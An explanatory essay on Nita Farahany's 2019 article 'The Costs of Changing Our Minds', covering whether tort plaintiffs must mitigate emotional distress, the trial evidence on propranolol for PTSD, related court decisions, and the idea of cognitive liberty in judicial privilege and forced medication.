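# Nita Farahany's "The Costs of Changing Our Minds" (Emory Law Journal, 2019)

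## The question the article asks and the science behind it

Nita Farahany's *The Costs of Changing Our Minds*, a 36-page article published in the *Emory Law Journal* in 2019, asks whether victims in personal injury cases must do what they can to reduce their own emotional suffering or else accept less money for it. Farahany, a professor of law and philosophy at Duke University, raised the question because neuroscientists were reporting that drugs might weaken painful memories, which is the kind of change her title refers to.

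Farahany opens with a woman who arrives at an emergency room a few hours after being raped. Her doctor could offer her propranolol, a blood-pressure drug from the 1960s, in the hope of keeping the fear out of her long-term memory. About a third of rape victims develop post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), a lasting condition in which a sound or a smell can make them relive the attack. Nobody can tell that night whether she will develop it. Farahany asks whether a court should reduce the woman's damages if she declines the drug, develops PTSD and later sues her attacker. A court would reduce them if he had stabbed her and she had refused treatment for the wound.

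Farahany takes it as obvious that the woman should be free to accept a safe drug, but how the law should treat a refusal is a harder question. If the drug made her memory fade, she might be a worse witness. Easing victims' suffering might also weaken public outrage at rape. And some people say that living through and remembering the worst thing that ever happened to them made them who they are.

### Damages and the duty to mitigate

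A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person, the plaintiff, can sue for money, called damages. The person sued is the defendant. A rape can also lead to a criminal trial, a separate case that the state brings to seek punishment. Some damages cover losses that come with a bill, such as hospital care. Pain-and-suffering damages cover fright, anxiety, humiliation, loss of enjoyment of life and similar harms, which nobody has a good way to price. Rabin (2016), in *Intangible Damages in American Tort Law*, presents California's model jury instruction as quite representative. Under that instruction, jurors award "reasonable compensation" with no definite standard for working out the amount.

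Farahany gives the usual reasons for awarding money for suffering, even though money can't undo it. The award gives the victim something in return for what she went through and expresses society's disapproval. A defendant who has to pay for the whole harm also has more reason to avoid causing it.

Under the doctrine of avoidable consequences, a plaintiff can't recover for harm she could have prevented by taking ordinary care, given her circumstances, to keep her injuries from getting worse. Lawyers also call this the duty to mitigate, which is slightly misleading, since nobody can sue her for breaking it and she only collects less. Suppose a stab wound causes $20,000 of harm, and an infection that antibiotics would have prevented causes another $30,000. If she unreasonably refused the antibiotics, the attacker owes her only the $20,000. If she had taken them, he would owe her $20,000 plus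 the price of the antibiotics.

Farahany's unfinished 2014 concept paper, an early version of *The Costs of Changing Our Minds*, gives the reasons for the rule. Society gains when accidents cost less, and the injured person is often best placed to keep the harm from getting worse. Courts and commentators agree that these reasons apply to physical wounds, but disagree about whether they apply to emotional suffering.

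Farahany argues for recognizing a right to cognitive liberty, meaning a person's right to self-determination over her own brain and mental experience. She contends that recognizing this right would clear up the courts' confusion about emotional distress and also make sense of rules elsewhere in law, such as those on the privilege that shields judges' deliberations and the forced medication of prisoners who are unfit for trial.

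The article has three parts. The first, only about five pages long, covers the science of changing memories and the problems that might follow. The second covers how tort law treats bodily pain and mental distress, what the doctrine of avoidable consequences requires, and how courts have handled plaintiffs who did not treat their emotional injuries. Farahany defines cognitive liberty in the third part and applies it to tort law, then to other areas of law.

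### How a drug might weaken a memory

A new memory takes time to become permanent. According to Farahany's 2014 concept paper, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, holds the memory for a while before the cortex stores it for the long term. During the transfer, the brain makes new proteins that strengthen the connections between neurons. This process, called consolidation, takes a day or two, and anything that interferes with it may leave the memory weak or keep it from forming.

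Fear makes consolidation stronger. A frightened person releases adrenaline and noradrenaline, and these stress hormones help fix the event in memory, apparently through the amygdala, a part of the brain central to fear. This is usually useful because dangerous things are worth remembering. But in *Pilot Study of Secondary Prevention of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder with Propranolol*, Pitman, Sanders and colleagues (2002) set out a theory that too much adrenaline during a trauma produces an overly strong emotional memory, which later appears as PTSD.

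Propranolol blocks the receptors on which these hormones act. Pitman and colleagues cite experiments in which it eliminated the memory-strengthening effect in both animals and people. Nadolol, a related drug that blocks the same kind of receptor but does not pass from the blood into the brain, did not eliminate it. So propranolol seems to work in the brain, not by slowing the heart. The theory also explains the hurry in Farahany's emergency room, because the drug has to reach the brain while the memory is still forming.

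There may be a later chance to disrupt a settled memory, because recalling it can make it unstable for a few hours, until the brain stores it again in a process called reconsolidation. A drug that disrupts reconsolidation would act on the original fear memory. Exposure therapy, by contrast, teaches the patient a new and rather fragile memory that suppresses the old one, as *From neuroscience to evidence based psychological treatments* explains. According to *Retrieval-Dependent Mechanisms Affecting Emotional Memory Persistence*, a memory becomes changeable when recall comes with a prediction error, a mismatch between what the person expects and what happens. Later researchers are in this respect more careful than Farahany, who wrote in the concept paper as if every act of recall reopened a memory. If they are right, a patient could well recall a trauma and take the drug without changing the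 memory.

Propranolol might dull the fear in a memory and leave the facts because the two are thought to be partly separate. Memory of what happened, and where, is declarative memory, which depends heavily on the hippocampus. The racing heart and the dread depend more on the amygdala, where propranolol is supposed to act. If the brain stores a memory again while the drug is suppressing the bodily alarm, the new version might come back without that alarm. *Effects of Propranolol, a β-noradrenergic Antagonist, on Memory Consolidation and Reconsolidation* offers some support, having found signs in mice that the drug changed the emotional side of a memory and left its context undisturbed.

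The emotional and factual parts of a memory don't separate cleanly, though. *Prevention of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder After Trauma*, a 2016 review, reports that healthy volunteers who took propranolol before hearing a distressing story remembered its general content as well as others did but lost some of the stressful elements. In a rape trial, the court may need to hear those elements. Farahany noted in the concept paper that taking the emotional charge out of a memory might weaken the factual part too.

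### What the trials found

In the concept paper, Farahany wrote that several studies had confirmed that propranolol given within six hours of a traumatic event "substantially reduced" PTSD. Her footnote, which relies on a summary by the psychologist Dean Kilpatrick, describes a ten-day placebo-controlled trial in which 18% of the propranolol group developed PTSD, compared with 30% of the placebo group.

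The original trial was a tiny pilot study by Pitman and colleagues. They randomized 41 emergency patients, most of whom had been in car accidents, 18 to propranolol and 23 to placebo. The percentages cover only the 31 who came back for assessment a month later. Two of the 11 on propranolol had PTSD, as did six of the 20 on placebo. At the placebo group's rate, about three of the 11 would have had it, so the apparent benefit was roughly one patient. The one-tailed p-value was .39, meaning that if propranolol did nothing, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the drug's favor about 39% of the time. Researchers usually want that figure below 5%.

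By three months the two groups had nearly identical symptom scores. But one result favored the drug. When patients listened to a recording that described their own trauma, six of 14 in the placebo group showed the bodily reactions typical of PTSD, compared with none of eight in the propranolol group. Pitman and colleagues said that conclusions would have to wait for larger studies.

Kilpatrick's second study was not randomized. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of propranolol in the prevention and treatment* that one of the 11 people who took propranolol had PTSD, compared with three of the eight who did not take it. When UCSF (2003) announced the result, the researcher it quoted wanted to see "five or ten replications".

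The 2016 review includes two later controlled studies of propranolol given soon after trauma, one by Pitman's own group, and neither found that the drug prevented PTSD. Amos, Stein and Ipser (2014), in *Pharmacological interventions for preventing post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*, had already found no evidence that it worked. Their review for Cochrane, a publisher of systematic reviews of medical research, came out five years before Farahany's article.

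A later Cochrane review, *Early pharmacological interventions for universal prevention of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* (Bertolini, Robertson and colleagues, 2022), pooled three trials of propranolol with 88 participants in total. The risk of PTSD at three months was 0.77 times the risk on placebo, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.31 to 1.92, so the drug might cut the risk by two thirds or nearly double it. Bertolini and colleagues rated this evidence as very low certainty and concluded that the research does not support giving any medicine to prevent PTSD. The same team's later Cochrane review, *Medicines to prevent post-traumatic stress disorder for people with acute traumatic stress* (2024), covered drugs for people who already had acute symptoms after a trauma. None of the eight trials it included had tested propranolol.

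The meta-analysis by Li and colleagues looks better for the drug. Across seven trials and 251 people, they found a relative risk of 0.65, with an interval from 0.45 to 0.93. But they mixed prevention trials with trials in people who had suffered from PTSD for months or years, and one of their trials compared propranolol with an antidepressant. They also report no notable physiological responses in either of Pitman's groups, but six placebo patients had them. The narrower Cochrane estimate fits a woman in an emergency room better.

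Trials of propranolol given at recall have had mixed results. In 2018 Alain Brunet's team gave 60 adults with long-standing PTSD either propranolol or a placebo before each of six weekly sessions spent going over a written account of their trauma. NEJM Journal Watch reports that symptoms improved by 38% on the drug and 24% on placebo, though only 15 patients in each group completed the full protocol. Pascal Roullet's team then ran a very similar trial with 66 patients, and a week after treatment the two groups did not differ significantly. *Pharmacological memory modulation to augment trauma-focused psychotherapy for PTSD*, a 2023 review, describes both trials. Roullet's reading sessions lasted 3–10 minutes, compared with 10–20 in Brunet's, which may or may not matter. Li and colleagues report that by three months Roullet's propranolol patients had kept improving while the placebo patients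 had slipped back.

Laboratory results are just as mixed. *Verbal manipulations of learning expectancy do not enhance reconsolidation* notes that several experiments eliminated a learned fear response by pairing recall with propranolol, while others failed to repeat the result. One of the failures, reported in *In Search for Boundary Conditions of Reconsolidation*, came from a laboratory with a long run of successes.

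A planned French trial may provide better evidence. It would give propranolol at recall to 76 women who have PTSD after violence. CTIS's *Women victims of violences* lists the trial as authorized, with recruitment pending. The women resemble Farahany's patient, except that they already have PTSD.

Farahany wrote in the concept paper that playing the video game Tetris within four hours of a trauma reduced "the flashback symptoms of PTSD", citing experiments by Emily Holmes's team. That overstated the work, since Holmes was studying experimental trauma in the laboratory, not patients with PTSD. The reasoning is that flashbacks are mostly visual, so a demanding visual task competes with them for the same mental resources. Playing the game is not supposed to help by itself. *A summary review of the development of using a brief imagery-competing task* explains that it is one part of a procedure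 in which the person typically first brings the memory briefly to mind.

This line of research has had much better results than the drug. *Visuospatial imagery-competing task interventions for reducing intrusive memories following real-world trauma* (Allahim, Alsallal and colleagues, 2026) pooled five randomized trials with 359 participants and found, with moderate certainty, that treated participants had about seven fewer intrusive memories a week than control groups. The effect on overall PTSD severity was smaller and less certain, and a crossover trial in people with chronic PTSD found no benefit. *A brief, digital, imagery-competing task intervention for stopping intrusive memories*, a recent British trial among health-care staff, found a median of 0.5 intrusive memories in the fourth week among treated participants, compared with five in each of the two control groups.

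### Whether the argument needs the drug

Farahany is fairly careful about propranolol itself, writing that it "could" blunt the memory of a rape. She is bolder when she writes that neuroscience already lets us forget selectively, by erasing parts of memories or even whole ones. No trial of propranolol in trauma patients had shown that by 2019, and none has since. The general account of memory is better supported. Memories take time to settle, stress hormones strengthen them, and recall can sometimes make them changeable again, but no pill uses these effects to reliably reduce suffering.

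As things stand, the woman in the emergency room keeps her damages without needing a new right. The doctrine requires only reasonable care, and it is reasonable to turn down a drug that nobody has shown to work.

She would have a good reply even if the early figures were right. If 30 of every 100 untreated patients develop PTSD, and 18 of every 100 treated patients do, then of every 30 who refuse the drug and fall ill, 18 would have fallen ill anyway. Civil courts generally ask what is more likely than not, and for any one of those 30, there is a 60% chance that the drug would not have prevented her PTSD. A defendant could still argue that it would have made her illness milder, but that is harder to prove. The comparison with the stab wound is weaker than it looks for the same reason, since a doctor can see a wound, but PTSD is only a risk on the night of the attack.

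Cognitive liberty starts to matter when a treatment is safe, cheap and effective, because a plaintiff who refused it can then no longer argue that it might not have worked. The propranolol case is therefore best read as a thought experiment about a drug that does not yet exist, and the legal question remains despite propranolol's poor results. Farahany's list of ways to change a mind includes meditation, psychotherapy and electrical stimulation. If larger trials confirm that the Tetris procedure works, it would be a harder test of her argument than propranolol is, since a plaintiff would have little reason to object to the side effects.

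Some of her other worries do depend on a drug that dulls memory, such as the worry that a witness will no longer recall the crime. These worries apply much less to established PTSD treatments such as trauma-focused cognitive behavioral therapy and prolonged exposure. In prolonged exposure, the patient repeatedly revisits the memory instead of dimming it. Allahim and colleagues describe the evidence for these therapies as robust and report dropout rates in trials of 20–35%. Farahany's question already arises in court when a plaintiff with PTSD cannot face such a therapy or quits halfway.

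## Must a plaintiff reduce her own emotional suffering?

A plaintiff who quits therapy loses damages only if the duty to mitigate covers emotional distress as well as physical injury. Whether it should depends on the duty's purpose, which is less settled than the rule's age would suggest. Summers (2023), in *Mitigation in the law of damages*, calls mitigation the most litigated doctrine in private law and argues that it still lacks a sound theoretical basis. The usual justifications are that it lowers the total cost of accidents, that the victim is best placed to prevent further harm, and that a defendant should not have to pay for harm the plaintiff could have avoided.

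### Do the reasons carry over?

In the argument from cost, the defendant is a kind of insurer. If he has to pay for everything that follows the injury, the plaintiff has less reason to spend time and effort on getting better, a problem economists call moral hazard. In a 2001 law student comment, *The Mitigation of Emotional Distress Damages*, Kontorovich argues that distress creates moral hazard too, and perhaps more of it, because nobody else can see how hard a plaintiff is trying to recover. Some torts require "severe" distress, so a plaintiff near the threshold could lose her whole claim by feeling better.

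A plaintiff may be tempted to stay miserable for money. Kontorovich argues that the misery itself weakens this temptation without removing it, much as a copayment does in an insurance policy. The bigger difficulty is that treatment reduces the total harm only if it burdens the patient less than the suffering it relieves. Psychiatric treatment can cause side effects, a loss of privacy when it comes up in a lawsuit, and a change in her own mind that she may not want. Kontorovich concludes that courts could not write a workable mitigation rule for distress and should instead award distress damages in fewer kinds of cases, such as those with a crippling wound. That limit would disadvantage the woman in Farahany's emergency room example, who may have no lasting physical injury.

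The second reason seems to carry over well, since only the plaintiff can take her pills or go to her therapy. But PTSD, unlike an infected cut, might keep her from seeking treatment. Avoiding reminders of the trauma is one of its symptoms, and trauma-focused therapy consists largely of such reminders. Some judges have recognized this problem. Kontorovich cites *Botek v. Mine Safety Appliance Corp.* (1992), in which a Pennsylvania court said that a plaintiff can still recover if his rejection of psychiatric treatment is part of his emotional injury.

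Fairness to the defendant matters most when he was merely careless. Lehman and Phelps write in *Avoidable Consequences*, a legal encyclopedia entry, that the doctrine does not apply to willful injury. If that is right, neither the rapist nor the robber in Farahany's opening comparison could invoke it, although she writes that a court would limit the stabbed victim's damages. Her question still matters because rape victims also sue landlords and others who negligently failed to protect them, and those defendants can invoke the doctrine.

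### What courts have done

Farahany sorts the decisions into cases that treat emotional distress differently from physical injury, cases that treat it the same, and physical-injury cases that might serve as analogies. Kontorovich found only about a dozen reported decisions that discussed mitigating emotional distress, and only two reduced an award.

In *Dohman v. Richard* (1973), the plaintiff had refused electroshock, which his doctor strongly recommended and thought had up to a 90% chance of helping. According to Kontorovich, the Louisiana appeals court did not doubt the treatment's value but set aside the ordinary medical rules because psychiatric treatment is meant to change a person's personality. In *EEOC v. Fred Meyer Stores* (2013), a federal judge in Oregon reversed his own earlier ruling and concluded that plaintiffs have no duty to mitigate emotional distress under Title VII, the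 federal law against employment discrimination.

Other judges keep the ordinary rule but apply it leniently, as the U.S. District Court for the District of South Carolina did in *In Re Air Crash Disaster at Charlotte, NC on July 2, 1994* (1997). Richard DeMary was the senior flight attendant on a USAir plane that crashed near Charlotte, killing 37 people. He dragged an injured colleague out of the wreck and went back for others while covered in fuel. More than two years later he had PTSD and depression, and every day he pictured a dead mother asking why he had not saved her children. The government, whose air traffic controllers had been negligent, accepted the diagnosis but disputed how long he would be ill. Its expert thought DeMary would probably recover fully within two years with proper treatment and should consider medication, which he had so far refused.

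Judge Joseph Anderson, who decided the case without a jury, accepted that North Carolina plaintiffs cannot recover losses that reasonable efforts would have prevented. He applied this rule to emotional distress but found that DeMary had done enough to satisfy it. DeMary had seen a psychologist almost every week, gone back to college, repaired a house and forced himself to fly again. Anderson found that declining antidepressants was "not a wholly unreasonable choice", attributed the refusal to the same self-reliance that had helped DeMary make progress, and deducted nothing. He awarded $220,000 for pain and suffering and later raised it to $300,000. The total, with lost income and $30,990 for future treatment, came to $649,821.42.

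In *Therapeutic Forgetting*, Kolber (2006) cites similar results for a plaintiff who refused psychiatric drugs because of their side effects and for a man who refused medication after being wrongly told he had HIV.

The two reductions that Kontorovich found came from local trial courts, which assumed that the rule covers distress. In *Tucker v. Town of Branford* (1998), a Connecticut woman refused medication that would have cured her within six months, and the court awarded her damages for only six months of distress. *Skaria v. State* (1981) is uncomfortably close to Farahany's example. A rape victim sued New York State as a landlord, and the court reduced her award because she had not followed her psychologist's advice to continue therapy after moving to a new city. The court did not accept her wish to conceal the rape as a reasonable excuse.

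A federal jury in Massachusetts made a much larger reduction in April 2018, in *Guzman v. Boeing Co.* (post-trial ruling 2019). Adriana Guzman was on a Boeing 757 that suddenly lost cabin pressure and dropped, and she thought she was going to die. Boeing agreed to pay for any harm the incident had caused. The jury put that harm at $2.2 million, nearly all of it for PTSD and depression, then subtracted $726,000, about a third, because it found she had failed to mitigate the harm.

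Guzman first spoke to a psychologist the morning after the flight and was still seeing the same psychologist at trial, more than seven years later. She refused antidepressants because one had made her feel ill years before, and she avoided psychiatrists partly because of the stigma in Costa Rica, where she lived. Boeing's expert testified that 12–16 sessions of therapy plus medication could resolve PTSD even years after the event. Boeing wanted a bigger deduction, but Judge Judith Dein let the verdict stand. Dein declined to rule that Guzman had to undergo any specific treatment, but held that the jury could reasonably find that she should have tried something different several years before the trial.

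DeMary and Guzman both developed PTSD after a terrifying flight, saw a psychologist regularly, and turned down antidepressants. Yet Guzman lost $726,000, while DeMary lost nothing. One difference is that Guzman's own psychologist had recommended medication, whereas in DeMary's case the other side's expert suggested it. Another is that a jury decided Guzman's case and a judge decided DeMary's. Neither difference establishes how much treatment would be enough for a future plaintiff, which supports Farahany's complaint that courts have never quite explained what a duty to mitigate distress requires.

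### Surgery and religion

Courts have much more experience with people who refuse treatment for physical injuries. They generally expect a plaintiff to accept minor surgery, but not an operation that is very painful or could kill her. They also tend to respect a refusal when treatment could fundamentally change the plaintiff's life. In *Cannon v. New Jersey Bell Telephone* (1987), which Kontorovich discusses, the court held that the plaintiff could reasonably refuse a recommended operation that had a 93% chance of success but up to a 15% chance of making him impotent. Most courts have likewise rejected the argument that a woman who becomes pregnant after a botched sterilization should reduce the cost by having an abortion or giving up the child.

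Plaintiffs who refuse treatment on religious grounds do much worse. In *Williams v. Bright* (1997), a New York appeals court held that jurors should ask whether a reasonably prudent person would have had hip and knee surgery, not whether a reasonably prudent Jehovah's Witness would have. In *Munn v. Algee* (1991), where a Jehovah's Witness died after refusing a blood transfusion, a federal appeals court found that applying the mitigation rule without a religious exemption did not violate the First Amendment.

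Kolber concludes that if even religious practice, which the Constitution protects, does not excuse a refusal of treatment, a deeply held wish to keep one's memories intact probably won't either. The *Cannon* decision suggests a better argument than an appeal to the plaintiff's own convictions. She could argue that any reasonable person might hesitate to take a drug that alters her memory, just as any reasonable man might hesitate to risk impotence.

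### What a refusal might cost

Even an unreasonable refusal does not reduce the plaintiff's damages unless the defendant can show that it probably made a difference. The judge in Guzman's case put this burden of proof on Boeing. An invented example, not one of Farahany's, shows how much money can depend on that burden.

Suppose a woman is raped in a building whose owner negligently left the entrance unlocked. She refuses propranolol, develops PTSD and sues the owner. The jury values the distress she would have suffered anyway at $100,000 and the additional distress from PTSD at $300,000. Assume that her refusal was unreasonable, that she is a typical patient, and that the drug either prevents PTSD completely or does nothing. Assume also that the PTSD rates Farahany cited in 2014, 30% without the drug and 18% with it, are exactly right.

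The drug would have had only a 40% chance of sparing the plaintiff, so the owner has to pay the full $400,000. If a better drug lowered the rate to 6%, it would prevent 24 of every 30 cases, or 80%, and she would lose the whole $300,000. A court could instead deduct in proportion to the chance, which would make both results less extreme.

| PTSD rate with the drug | Chance it would have spared her | Award if the owner must prove "more likely than not" | Award if the court deducts in proportion |
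|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 40% | $400,000 | $280,000 |
| 6% | 80% | $100,000 | $160,000 |

Under the usual standard, refusing the drug starts to reduce damages when the drug would lower the rate below 15%, half the untreated figure. A modest improvement in a drug could therefore mean that a plaintiff who refuses it loses $300,000 instead of nothing. Real cases are more complicated because a treatment may shorten an illness without preventing it. In *Tucker*, the court awarded damages for the months the illness would have lasted with treatment.

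### What the scholars disagree about

Kevin Klein and Nicole Hininger argued in 2004 that the case for making plaintiffs minimize psychological harm was getting stronger as courts gave more weight to psychological evidence. They also observed that decisions reducing damages for such harm were "few and far between". Noah (2009), in *Comfortably Numb*, agreed that the rule should apply, reasoning that distress is just another injury that partly responds to treatment. But according to a note in Farahany's 2014 concept paper, Noah thought Klein and Hininger had overstated how hostile judges were to the idea.

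Reported reductions are rare, but Kontorovich found no court that had held distress exempt from the duty to mitigate as of 2001, and plaintiffs like DeMary won because judges thought they had behaved reasonably. Reported decisions may also undercount reductions, since a jury can reduce an award for failure to mitigate without any judge writing about it. Dein wrote about Guzman's verdict because Boeing challenged it.

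Chamallas's 2024 article *Trauma Damages* also argues that tort law should stop separating physical from emotional harm, but for nearly the opposite reason. She wants trauma victims, including rape victims, to receive more compensation. If courts took her advice, defendants could argue that a plaintiff must treat her distress as she would a physical injury.

Kolber was mainly defending people who want to take memory-dampening drugs. The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush, had worried that such drugs might keep people from coming to terms with trauma or tamper with their identities. Kolber replied that these worries did not justify broad restrictions and that people are entitled to a "freedom of memory". He expected that as treatments improved, courts awarding damages would become less forgiving of plaintiffs who refused them. But a plaintiff may need a vivid memory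 to prove her case. A drug that dulled her memory of the facts along with the pain could make her lose the lawsuit, and that risk alone might make it reasonable to refuse.

Farahany wrote in 2019 that only a few articles had addressed the issue, and that none had tried to place it in its wider scientific, philosophical and ethical context. In the 2014 paper she said more pointedly that earlier articles on mitigating distress entirely overlooked cognitive liberty. These claims are a little unfair to Kontorovich, who discussed autonomy at some length, and more unfair to Kolber, whose article is largely about ethics. Kolber even quoted an advocate of cognitive liberty, Richard Boire, who held that the law should neither compel nor prohibit changes to a person's own memory.

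Kolber's response to Boire also challenges Farahany. Even if everyone is free to take or refuse such a drug, a court still has to decide who pays for the suffering that follows a refusal. A right to cognitive liberty settles that question only if it also protects people from losing damages for how they exercise the right.

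## The right to cognitive liberty and what it decides

In her 2014 concept paper, Farahany describes cognitive liberty as a value covering a person's interests in their own brain. She lists freedom of thought and rumination, self-access, self-alteration and self-determination, and adds that changing someone's brain requires that person's consent. In *The Battle for Your Brain*, a 2024 interview with Grimm, a retired judge, she explains self-access as a right to information about one's own brain, such as whether one is actually stressed. Self-alteration includes even drinking a glass of wine or going to law school.

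### Where the idea came from

Ienca (2021), in *On Neurorights*, a history of proposed rights over the brain and mind, traces the term "cognitive liberty" to Richard Boire and Wrye Sententia in the early 2000s. Farahany told Grimm that she "first proposed cognitive liberty in 2012", in two articles on whether the Fourth and Fifth Amendments would protect criminal defendants from brain-reading technology. The term was at least ten years old by then, so she did not coin it, although the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Cognitive Liberty* credits her with it.

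Around 2000, Boire called control of one's own consciousness "the quintessence of freedom" in *On Cognitive Liberty*. He argued mainly against drug prohibition, which he saw as a war on mental states. The Center for Cognitive Liberty and Ethics, which he co-founded, wanted to ban forcing people to take mind-altering drugs and to stop punishing people who choose to take them, as long as they harm nobody else. Ienca quotes Sententia's definition of cognitive liberty, "the right and freedom to control one's own consciousness and electrochemical thought process". The German legal scholar Jan-Christoph Bublitz later called cognitive liberty a basic human right that guarantees a person's sovereignty over her own mind.

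These definitions differ more in emphasis than in content. Farahany's is more explicit about access to information from the brain, which matters more as brain sensors improve. Boire and the Center were mostly worried about governments, whereas she applies the right when one private person sues another for money.

The 2019 abstract calls cognitive liberty "groundbreaking" and says "many of our most cherished freedoms" depend on it. Boire had already described it as the source of "some of our most cherished and protected freedoms", and Sententia thought nearly every other freedom depended on it. Justice Benjamin Cardozo said much the same about freedom of thought in 1937. Cognitive liberty had also been linked to painful memories before 2019. Else (2004), in *We Hold These Freedoms to Be Self-Evident*, opened an interview with Boire by asking readers whether they would want to block traumatic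 memories, and whether they would be happy for someone else to do it for them. Farahany added a use for the idea in the law of damages.

### The argument against reducing damages

"The Unmitigated Mind", the part of the 2014 paper meant to answer the tort question, contains only three headings, on pain, PTSD and depression, but the introduction shows Farahany's reasoning. She writes that the interest at stake is distinct from "liberty" in the ordinary sense. She also worries that the law may encourage or even oblige people to alter their brains by penalizing them for refusing. If both points are right, courts should abandon or at least limit the mitigation rule for such refusals.

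Some of the objections below come from published work, and those carry a name. The others are simply what a defendant's lawyer might argue.

A lawyer could deny that cognitive liberty is a distinct interest. A man who refuses knee surgery is also deciding what happens to him, and he can lose part of his damages for it. The usual account of medical consent does not single out the mind either. Douglas and Forsberg (2021), in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right*, show that medical law textbooks explain the need for consent by saying it is unlawful to touch a patient without it. On that account, the law protects the mind only from interventions that involve touching the body.

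Farahany's best reply is that treating the mind can change the person who has to live with the result, whereas a patient with a new knee still has the same memories and attachments. This is a good reason to respect some refusals of mental treatment, but not all, because a week of sleeping pills changes a person much less than an amputation does.

The reply also doesn't fit the distinction courts have drawn between emotional and physical injuries. Suppose a plaintiff is miserable about a facial scar that minor surgery would remove. Her injury is distress, but the surgery wouldn't act on her brain, so cognitive liberty gives her no special reason to refuse it. Now suppose a car crash leaves a man with epilepsy, and the drug that controls his seizures dulls his thinking. His injury is physical, yet he has the kind of objection Farahany wants to protect. If cognitive liberty justifies an exception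 to the mitigation rule, the exception should depend on what the treatment does to the mind, whatever kind of injury it treats. That would not support a rule that plaintiffs never have to mitigate emotional distress.

The lawyer could also argue that reducing a plaintiff's damages is not the same as forcing an injection on her. Farahany has an answer in another of her examples, the laws four states passed in 2012 to stop employers from asking for workers' social media passwords. She counts this dispute among those that involve cognitive liberty. An employer who asks for a password doesn't force anyone to hand it over. He can hire someone else, but legislators still thought that was too much pressure. A plaintiff may face more pressure than that. The woman in the earlier example lost $300,000 because she refused the better drug, and she would have lost more if her PTSD had been worse.

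Not every pressure on a decision violates the right, though. Boire accepted that cognitive liberty "cannot mean cognitive isolation", since friends and advertisements constantly change people's minds. Whether a reduction in damages goes too far depends partly on why courts make it. If the purpose is to lower the cost of accidents, the reduction is meant to get the plaintiff to take the drug, so it is hard to deny that it puts pressure on her. If courts instead reduce damages to be fair to the defendant, they can honestly say that they don't mind what she chooses.

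The defendant's strongest argument is fairness, because he pays for the plaintiff's choice to refuse treatment. This is essentially Kolber's reply to Boire. Farahany told Grimm that one person's cognitive liberty does not trade off against another's and that it is "not a zero-sum game", but she was talking about technology companies. With damages, every dollar the plaintiff keeps comes from the defendant. Suppose a $500 treatment would certainly have prevented $300,000 worth of distress. If the plaintiff may refuse it and still recover full damages, a careless landlord pays $300,000 for harm that $500 would have avoided.

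The best answer is that the landlord helped put her in this position, since before the attack she did not have to choose between a drug that might change her memory and a risk of years of PTSD. Tort law already makes defendants pay extra when a victim is unusually frail. But given how courts treat religious refusals, Farahany needs a reason why memories deserve more protection than faith.

Neuroscience creates a different problem, because if distress is a state of the brain, it is arguably a bodily injury like any other. *Scanning for Justice*, a student note, calls tort law's division between physical and mental injury "outmoded". Lawrence (2025), in *Cognitive Compelling Interests*, speculates that arguments from cognitive liberty may one day be hard to tell apart from arguments about bodily autonomy. Victims might benefit from ending the division. Persad (2016) points out that American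 law disfavors claims for emotional distress, stops prisoners from suing over purely psychological injuries, and taxes damages for emotional injuries but not for physical ones.

Farahany could accept all of this and still say that changing a memory matters more to most people than changing a knee, just as losing an eye matters more than losing a toe. But that is a difference of degree, which she could defend without claiming that cognitive liberty is distinct from ordinary liberty.

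### How far the rule would give way

The 2019 abstract does not say whether cognitive liberty would let a plaintiff refuse every treatment without losing money. The right could affect the rule in at least three ways.

Courts could exempt these refusals completely. The woman in the building example would then receive her full $400,000, no matter how good the drug was or why she refused it. This rule is the simplest but also the hardest on a defendant who was merely careless.

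At the other extreme, jurors could treat the effect on a plaintiff's mind as one more factor that might make her refusal reasonable. That would change very little, since the judge in the Charlotte air crash case reached a similar result without any new right.

As a middle course, courts could rule that nobody has to accept a treatment that alters memory or personality, and keep the ordinary rule for everything else. This fits the objections best, because it protects the refusals that matter most and leaves the defendant some protection. But courts would have to decide which treatments count as alterations. Farahany lists psychotherapy and even meditation among the ways to change a mind. If they count, the middle course is nearly a complete exemption. If they don't, a rape victim who stops going to therapy, like the plaintiff in *Skaria*, could still lose part of her award.

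### Judges' private thoughts

Outside tort law, Farahany also sees cognitive liberty at work in the privilege that lets judges keep their deliberations secret.

In 2010, a Massachusetts district attorney complained that a judge was biased against the prosecution. The lawyer investigating the complaint demanded the judge's notes, notebooks and diaries about the disputed cases, because bias is hard to prove without knowing what a judge was thinking. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court blocked the demand (*In re Enforcement of a Subpoena*, 2012) and recognized an absolute privilege for a judge's thought processes in reaching a decision, whether the judge kept them in mind or wrote them down privately. Investigators can still use what a judge says and does in public, and the court listed several judges whom the state had disciplined on such evidence.

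The concept paper's questions are where this tradition comes from and whether it can survive modern neuroscience. Cognitive liberty would base the tradition on the judge's right to her own thoughts, but the court gave other reasons for it. Judgments would never be final if the losing side could attack them by questioning the judge about her thinking. Judges also decide better when they can speak frankly with their clerks, and they need to be free from outside pressure. The court mentioned judges' personal interests only in passing, and cited a West Virginia decision for the view that the protection benefits the public more than the judge.

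The limits of the privilege fit the court's reasons better than Farahany's. The privilege covers a judge's confidential conversations with staff, which are not inside anyone's head. According to the Massachusetts Court System's *Section 527. Judicial deliberation privilege* (2025), a court has even applied it to an accidentally recorded conversation between a judge and a clerk. But it does not cover a judge's memory of events outside deliberations, although those memories are as private as any other thought.

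Ordinary witnesses do not have this privilege. A businesswoman sued for fraud may have to testify about what she knew and intended. If the judge's privilege came from a right that everyone has, the businesswoman could refuse to answer too. Farahany told Grimm that mental privacy is a relative right, meaning society's interests can sometimes outweigh it. The judge's privilege is absolute because of the judge's job.

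A right to cognitive liberty might add more protection if a machine could read thoughts directly. The Massachusetts privilege already covers thoughts a judge keeps to herself, so the new right would mainly help people who are not judges.

### Medicating a defendant for trial

Charles Sell, a dentist with a long history of delusions, once called the police to report a leopard boarding a bus. The federal government charged him with insurance fraud and later with trying to have a witness and an FBI agent murdered. A magistrate found him unfit to stand trial. The staff of a prison medical center wanted to give him antipsychotic drugs, but he refused.

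In *Sell v. United States* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government may sometimes medicate a defendant by force to make him fit for trial on serious charges. The treatment must be medically appropriate and substantially unlikely to have side effects that could make the trial unfair. It must also be necessary to further important government interests in the trial, taking account of less intrusive alternatives. The Court set aside the order to medicate Sell because the lower court had not found that these conditions were met.

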